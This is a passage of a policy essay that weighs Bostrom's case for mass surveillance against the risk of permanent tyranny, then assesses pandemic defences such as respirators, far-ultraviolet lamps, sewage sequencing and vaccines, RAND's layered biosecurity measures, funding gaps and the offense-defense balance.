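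The worst possibility is a tyranny that nobody can remove. Dictatorships have usually ended through revolt, a split among the rulers, or defeat by another country. A government that could hear every conversation could stop a revolt at its first meeting, and a world government would have no rivals to defeat it. Bostrom accepts that if such a government adopted a bad ideology, political progress might end permanently. He also considers that rulers might kill much of their own population once AI police could suppress resistance and robots could do people's jobs, though he thinks rulers would also have less reason to kill them in many such scenarios.

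Whether surveillance is worth the risk of tyranny depends on how likely a catastrophe would be without it. Suppose surveillance cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 90 per cent but adds a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe without surveillance | Chance of avoiding it for a century | Chance of avoiding both catastrophe and tyranny with surveillance |
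|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 60% |

If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance is the better choice in the first row and a disastrous one in the second. We can't tell from the record of past attacks which row we are in, so nobody has good grounds for building the system today. This comparison quantifies Hanson's worry about disasters caused by stronger government.

### Bostrom's reply

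Bostrom says that his argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, but he doesn't say that anyone should build the Panopticon. He says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor. His argument also supports only a narrow power, the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes.

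This reply is fair philosophically, but in practice the narrow power is hard to separate from the broad one, because a camera that can record someone building a bomb can also record him printing a leaflet. Only the government's rules would keep it from using the same equipment for both.

Bostrom's more challenging argument is that waiting for a specific danger to appear may leave too little time to build the system. He argues that a reliable system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours ahead, for instance if a blogger explained how anyone could use a new laboratory result to cause mass destruction. A clear danger also does not guarantee action. Everybody accepted during the Cold War that a nuclear war was possible, but after decades of effort governments had agreed only on limited disarmament. He therefore considers building the system in advance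 and leaving most of it switched off.

Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police could turn on only with a warrant. The government might respect the rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone worse took office. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is real. He proposes designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it, and so that each official sees only what he needs. He adds that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis, when frightened governments would build whatever they could. That is possible, since governments expanded surveillance quickly after 11 September 2001. But a system on standby might also make the crisis version easier to introduce, because most of the work would already be done.

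Building the system early also has a technical weakness, because nobody can program it to detect preparations for an attack that uses a still-unknown technology. In the first days after the discovery, when the system would matter most, its operators would have no examples of real plotters and would have to guess at the warning signs. They would probably flag far more innocent people, and miss more plotters, than assumed in the earlier calculations.

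### Watching fewer people

Bostrom himself says it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as better tracking of biological materials and equipment and closer monitoring of scientists in laboratories. Narrower monitoring is less intrusive, but whether it also means a larger share of plotters among those watched depends on who is watched.

Monitoring a smaller group makes flags more reliable only if plotters are more common in that group. If a government monitors 100,000 people picked at random, each still has a one-in-a-million chance of being a plotter, and about one flag in a thousand is still right. Suppose instead that every plotter has to make a certain unusual purchase, but only one harmless person in a thousand ever makes it. The buyers then include all 8,000 plotters and about 8 million other people. Among them, the same detector finds 7,920 plotters and flags about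 8,000 innocent people, so about half its flags are right. The government also doesn't have to monitor the other 99.9 per cent of humanity.

This is the best argument for monitoring purchases such as dangerous DNA sequences, where customer screening is already used to find suspicious buyers. The argument depends on the purchase being both necessary and unusual. If half the plotters could manage without it, monitoring would miss that half, however good the detector was.

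Monitoring laboratories would affect few people, because few scientists work with the most dangerous material. They know about the monitoring when they take the job, and it needn't extend to their homes. Most of their laboratory work also follows written procedures, so a departure is easier to notice than strange behaviour at home. If 10,000 people worked under such a system and it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them a year, supervisors would have ten false alarms to investigate, which they could do carefully and without ruining anyone's career. But most genuine alarms would probably concern carelessness. If one person in a million were a plotter, a group of 10,000 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing one.

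AI accounts fall in between. People who ask a model for help with something dangerous are presumably more likely than others to be planning it, and the company can see a whole conversation, whereas a seller sees one order. However, people can easily open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, and a more careful person could use an open-weight model instead. Monitoring accounts will therefore mainly catch impulsive or careless people. Such people commit many ordinary murders, so monitoring is worth doing as long as companies publish how many users they report and what the police find. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the threshold for reporting is too high or too low.

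Narrow monitoring fails against the danger that led Bostrom to consider the Panopticon. If a weapon can be made from glass, metal and a battery, an attacker doesn't have to make unusual purchases, work in a laboratory where cameras could be installed, or ask an AI model for help.

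## Pandemic defence: protection that works without universal restraint

Most of the harm from a deliberately spread virus comes after its release, as people infect one another, and a government can interrupt that spread without ever having suspected the attacker. Defence can therefore aim to keep any one attack from becoming a catastrophe, rather than to stop every attacker. Michael Nielsen's point about "recipes for ruin" suggests that a virus that would bring down an unprepared country might be a manageable emergency in a prepared one.

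### Adapting to a capability that has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a chain much like Anderljung and Hazell's misuse chain, running from the development of a capability through its spread, its dangerous use and the initial harm to the wider damage. Most policy on advanced AI acts on the first two links, by changing what developers build or who can get it. Adaptation acts on the later links, taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread.

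"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes that use less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. The paper's examples are election manipulation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of control to AI, but the categories also apply to pandemics. DNA screening and the threat of punishment are forms of avoidance. Clean air is a defence, because it can keep the first infections from becoming an epidemic. Vaccines, treatment and emergency food supplies are remedies.

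The main argument for adaptation is that AI training costs are falling, which also weakens chip controls. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Societies often adapt slowly, though. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to follow a continual cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep doing this, which is broader than the ability to limit the harm of an attack. They point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Governments have only weeks to respond to a pandemic, so most of the cycle has to happen before it starts.

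### Why partial participation can be enough

Scott Barrett's formula for eradicating a disease also shows when a new one stops spreading. If each case infects three others when nobody takes precautions, the outbreak shrinks once transmission falls by more than two-thirds, because each case then infects fewer than one other person. For a measure that reaches a share c of all transmission and blocks a share e of what it reaches:

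**new infections per case = R₀ × (1 − e × c)**

Suppose R₀ is 3, and a measure reaches 85 per cent of transmission and blocks 80 per cent of what it reaches. It then blocks 68 per cent of all transmission (0.85 × 0.8), and new infections per case fall from 3 to 0.96. The outbreak dies out even though the measure fails to block 32 per cent of transmission. By contrast, restraint in the first worked example had to prevent about 99.9 per cent of attacks to bring the ten-year risk down to 1 per cent.

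| New infections per case without precautions | Cut in transmission needed | Coverage needed if the measure blocks 80% | Coverage needed if it blocks 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 70% |
| 5.5 | 82% | Fails even at 100% | 86% |

A figure of 0.96 leaves almost no margin. An outbreak that begins with one person would reach 25 people on average, and new cases would take about 17 rounds of infection to halve. At 0.5, the average outbreak would reach two people and new cases would halve every round.

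The formula assumes that people mix at random. If unprotected people mostly meet one another, the disease can keep spreading among them at nearly full speed. Coverage here also means a share of transmission rather than a share of people, since some people, such as bus drivers, meet far more strangers than others do. People also get tired of precautions, so a measure that works in the first month may fail in the sixth.

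Precautions against COVID-19 came close to the threshold of one new infection per case, below which an outbreak shrinks. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that countries' typical measures cut transmission by 62 to 77 per cent. With an R₀ of 3, that leaves between 0.69 and 1.14 new infections per case, which may help to explain why some countries held back the original virus for a time and others couldn't. The paper puts R₀ for the later Omicron variant at roughly 4 to 5.5. At 5.5, even a 77 per cent cut leaves 1.27 new infections per case, so the disease still spreads.

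Protection still helps if it slows a disease's spread without bringing it below one new infection per case. In a simple model where nobody starts out immune, a disease with three new infections per case eventually reaches about 94 per cent of people, compared with about 31 per cent at 1.2 new infections per case.

Pandemic defences can also protect a country without its neighbours' cooperation, unlike universal surveillance or a ban on mirror bacteria. If each case in the country infects an average of 0.5 others, each infected traveller who arrives starts an outbreak of only two people on average, including the traveller. Neighbours still matter, because a virus that spreads freely in a poorly protected country has more chances to evolve to spread faster. Gopal and colleagues give Omicron as an example.

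### Two pandemics worse than COVID-19

Gopal and colleagues test defences against two imagined pandemics, "wildfire" and "stealth". A wildfire disease kills more than 20 per cent of the people who fall ill and has an R₀ above 5.5. It could bring down a society without killing most of its people. If the workers who supply food, water, power and law enforcement die or stay at home, other people have to go out for supplies, which spreads the disease and disrupts services further. Fear alone might start this cycle, even while cases were falling.

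A stealth disease causes few symptoms at first and serious harm years later. By the time people begin to fall ill, it has already reached most of the population. No known natural disease combines such rapid spread with such delayed and severe harm.

Neither scenario is likely to arise naturally. Gopal and colleagues put the yearly chance of a natural wildfire pandemic between negligible and 0.1 per cent. Their estimate for a deliberate one is a few per cent to more than 10 per cent a year, but it applies only if instructions for making such a disease become public while people can still buy unscreened DNA, so it is not an estimate of present risk. The forecasters surveyed after the laboratory trial gave a 0.2 per cent chance of a much milder outbreak in 2028.

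### Protective equipment for essential workers

An N95 mask should block 95 per cent of fine particles. In practice, according to Gopal and colleagues, it blocks 57 to 86 per cent of coronavirus particles when worn loosely and 79 to 90 per cent when worn correctly. The highest figure, 90 per cent, exceeds the 82 per cent needed against a disease with an R₀ of 5.5, but masks would provide that protection only if everybody wore one correctly whenever they could infect someone.

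An essential worker also wants to know his own chance of dying. Suppose that without protection he would have a 50 per cent chance of catching a disease that kills a fifth of its victims. His chance of dying would be one in ten. A mask that cuts his risk of infection tenfold would reduce this to one in a hundred, and many people would still refuse to go to work. Gopal and colleagues say that breathing only air cleaned by a very fine (HEPA) filter cuts the risk of infection nearly 10,000-fold, which would reduce his chance of dying to about one in 100,000.

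They therefore want governments to stockpile equipment that pumps clean air around the wearer's face, so that air leaks outwards instead of inwards. Powered respirators already do this, but they are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. The 2023 target was a device that costs about $200, fits more than 90 per cent of people without individual testing, and is comfortable to wear for long hours every day for months. At that price, equipping 20 million workers would cost $4 billion. Nobody had yet met the target, and existing rules for approving respirators suited filters better than newer ways of sterilizing air.

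This standard may be too demanding to wait for. Reusable rubber respirators are available now, and tenfold protection for everyone would reduce new infections per case from 5.5 to 0.55. Gopal and colleagues doubt that most wearers would get that much protection without individual fitting, which isn't practical for millions of people. A government could stockpile these respirators while continuing to fund better ones.

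It also has to decide in advance who gets the equipment. Gopal and colleagues put the people who provide food, water, power and law enforcement first, along with those who make more respirators. The workers who supply spare parts come next. If there isn't enough for everyone, doctors and nurses come third, because without them many patients would die but society would not collapse. A repair worker who never shares a room with anybody doesn't need a respirator. Because international trade would probably stop, each country would need its own factories and materials.

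### Cleaner indoor air

Most diseases that could spread this fast travel through the air or on surfaces, so treating the air in buildings can block some transmission whatever the disease. The simplest methods are ventilation and filters. Ultraviolet lamps can also kill germs, but conventional ones can harm skin and eyes, so they have to shine above people's heads.

Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometres. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that it hardly gets past the outer layers of the skin and eyes, but viruses are small enough for it to pass through and destroy them. Gopal and colleagues report that, at levels North American workplaces already treat as safe, the light can inactivate 90 per cent of airborne viruses within a minute. That is several times as fast as aircraft ventilation.

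That figure is for viruses in the air, and the number of people who avoid infection could be quite different. Someone standing close to a sick person may breathe in the virus before the light has time to work. In 1940s schools, overhead ultraviolet lamps helped suppress some diseases, but they did much less when the children also travelled in buses without lamps. If half of all transmission happens in public buildings and lamps block 90 per cent of it there, new infections per case fall from 3 to 1.65. A second measure that halved the remaining transmission would reduce that to 0.83.

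Cleaner air is the only one of these measures that works before anyone knows there is an outbreak. It also protects people who think the outbreak is a hoax, and it has benefits in ordinary years. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that infectious disease costs American employers $300 billion a year in lost productivity, so preventing a tenth of this would save them $30 billion a year.

The far-ultraviolet lamps were not ready for every building when they wrote. They wanted trials that count infections, more research on the safety of brighter light, and cheaper lamps. The lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms with these lamps still need ventilation. Better ventilation and filters can be installed now.

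### Early detection by sequencing

A laboratory test usually looks for one known germ, so it would miss a disease nobody had anticipated. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample. Gopal and colleagues propose regularly sequencing sewage from aircraft and travel hubs this way, and flagging any sequence that keeps becoming more common. A disease has to spread to cause a pandemic, so this method could catch one that matches nothing on a list of known dangers.

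Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every week, noticing a disease four weeks sooner means that only a sixteenth as many people have it when the response begins.

In August 2026 a national system of this kind was still a proposal in the United States. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a law that sets how much of the country monitoring must cover and how quickly it must find a threat. They would fund the system through a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, which would release emergency money automatically and match what states and cities spend. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) proposes using AI to look for unusual patterns in human, animal, plant and environmental data together, and says the data and specialists have to be in place before a crisis.

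The main difficulty with a stealth pandemic is getting people to act on a warning. Harmless sequences also become more common, so experts would have to decide which increases matter. Gopal and colleagues think scientists would agree at once if a virus showed clear signs that someone had designed it to do harm, but might not agree at all if it looked natural. Politicians would then have to order costly precautions while nobody was in hospital, against a harm due after most of them had left office. Gopal and colleagues suggest recruiting respected doctors and scientists beforehand to examine the evidence and explain it to the public. That should help, but they expect many people to dismiss the warning anyway.

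### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021. But the world took 586 days to develop COVID-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. The American government aims to make vaccines widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new germ. Omicron infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery, so even vaccines that met this target would have arrived too late for most of that wave.

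How much a fast vaccine helps therefore depends on the other measures. If respirators and clean air keep each case from infecting more than about one other person, the number of people infected will still be small when the vaccine arrives. If nothing slows the disease, most of the doses will come too late.

Governments can also prepare before an attack. The War on the Rocks article argues that AI tools can modify existing viruses but can't yet invent wholly new ones. It concludes that defence rests mainly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses, since vaccines and drugs against them would be useful whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. The argument will weaken if the tools improve, but known viruses will still be dangerous.

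A vaccine would do little for people already infected with a stealth disease, who would need a treatment before the delayed harm began. Drugs can hold off a fatal infection for decades, as they do with HIV, but researchers needed about 15 years from the first recognized cases of AIDS to find a combination that did so reliably.

| Measure | Against a wildfire pandemic | Against a stealth pandemic |
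|---|---|---|
| Respirators for essential workers | Keep food, water and power flowing | Useful only once people believe the warning |
| Cleaner indoor air | Slows the spread, probably not enough alone | Slows the spread even if nobody has noticed it |
| Sequencing | Gains some time, though hospitals would soon notice anyway | Essential, since nobody looks ill |
| Vaccines and treatments | Too late for the first wave unless other measures slow it | Could save many people if the warning comes early |

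### RAND's nine measures

According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND's strategy of August 2026, by contrast, aims mainly to stop a release rather than cope with one afterwards, and covers only events about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse. In a RAND (2026) podcast, the strategy's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that disasters of this size are not hard to imagine, because the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people.

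RAND groups its nine measures as follows:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of customers and of the products needed to make a weapon.
- Three deter attackers through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

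The sharing matters because an attacker may ask several AI models for help and order from several suppliers, so each company would see only something slightly odd.

Weak layers can combine into strong protection if they fail independently. If each of the nine layers stopped 30 per cent of the attackers who reached it, together they would stop 96 per cent. To stop 99.9 per cent, each would have to stop about 54 per cent. But the failures are probably linked, since an attacker with the skill and money to get past one layer can often get past the next.

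Restrictions on AI tools and customer screening are probably the clearest examples of measures that would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone, because an attacker can download a foreign model or buy from a foreign supplier. Monitoring AI use has the same weakness. Early warning also works better with other countries' data, since an outbreak may begin anywhere. A rapid response at home depends much less on foreign governments, although it may need imported supplies.

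The hardest measures would also take more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer. Guerra told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, so there may still be time to build some of these measures. But open-weight models trail the leading ones by months, so a four-year project that starts after a dangerous capability appears will finish years after open-weight models have that capability.

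### Who pays for it

Funding for this work remains small and unreliable. The international office that supports the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has four staff and $2.2 million a year (Scharfman and Strahle, *Biosecurity Strategy*, 2026), less than the annual sales of an average American McDonald's.

The United States spends far more than that, but Congress let parts of its main pandemic preparedness law lapse in 2023. In February 2026, recommendations published on The Republic of Agora (2026) still included renewing and funding the law, along with the national stockpile and the agency that pays for new vaccines and drugs. In August 2025, the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind some of the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. Scharfman and Strahle expect large new sums from philanthropists, who could pay for research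 and trials but are less likely to equip millions of workers or maintain a national monitoring network for decades.

Governments have poor incentives to pay for preparations against rare events. If a severe pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of starting in any year, a leader with a four-year term has a 96 per cent chance of leaving office without one. Voters will then see the cost of the preparations but no benefit from them. This is one reason to prefer measures that also help in ordinary years, such as cleaner air.

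Stockpiles also cost money to maintain. If respirators last five years, replacing a $4 billion stockpile as it expires costs $800 million a year. The United States distributed tens of millions of masks from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. Gopal and colleagues suggest selling the oldest stock before it expires, which recovers some of the cost and tests whether the delivery system works.

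### When attackers adapt

Defence does not need everyone's cooperation, but a large number of attacks can still defeat it. If a country's defences have a 90 per cent chance of containing any one attack, the chance that at least one of ten attacks gets through is about 65 per cent. Access controls and deterrence therefore remain useful even where defences are good, because they reduce the number of attacks. Defences can also limit the harm from an attack they fail to contain, since the disease may still spread more slowly and kill fewer people.

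Attackers can also study the defences and choose a disease accordingly. Scharfman and Strahle think AI helps attackers sooner than defenders, because better models can spread within months while factories and ventilation systems take years to build. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes a RAND team's view that biology currently favours the attacker. Defenders have more money and better laboratories, and can work in the open, but these advantages may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

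In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how such a balance changes as both sides invest more. In their simple models of land invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a program might have ten flaws, and each side might independently find any given flaw with the same probability, which rises with investment. The attacker succeeds if he finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If the probability is 1 per cent, he succeeds about 10 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent he succeeds 94 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent his chance falls back to about 10 per cent, because the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

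Whether biology follows this pattern probably depends on the type of defence. A vaccine works against one disease or a few related ones, and there are far too many possible diseases to make a vaccine for each. With vaccines, then, more investment on both sides could keep favouring the attacker for a long time. Respirators and clean air work against almost anything that spreads through the air, so a country that uses them to block enough transmission protects itself against thousands of possible diseases at once. To overcome them, an attacker would need a disease that spreads much faster or by another route. This is a good reason for governments to put a larger share of funding into these general defences than they do now, though nobody has tested them against a disease as bad as the wildfire scenario.

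In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about relying on defence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to build the means to halt advanced AI development worldwide. They argue that some technologies, including biological weapons, appear much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. This is too sweeping for biology as a whole, because it groups a contagious virus that clean air might stop with mirror bacteria, which could also attack crops and wild plants. But their broader objection is sound, because protection from one weapon doesn't help against another. A country that could stop every airborne disease would still have no defence against a nuclear bomb if anyone could make one at home.
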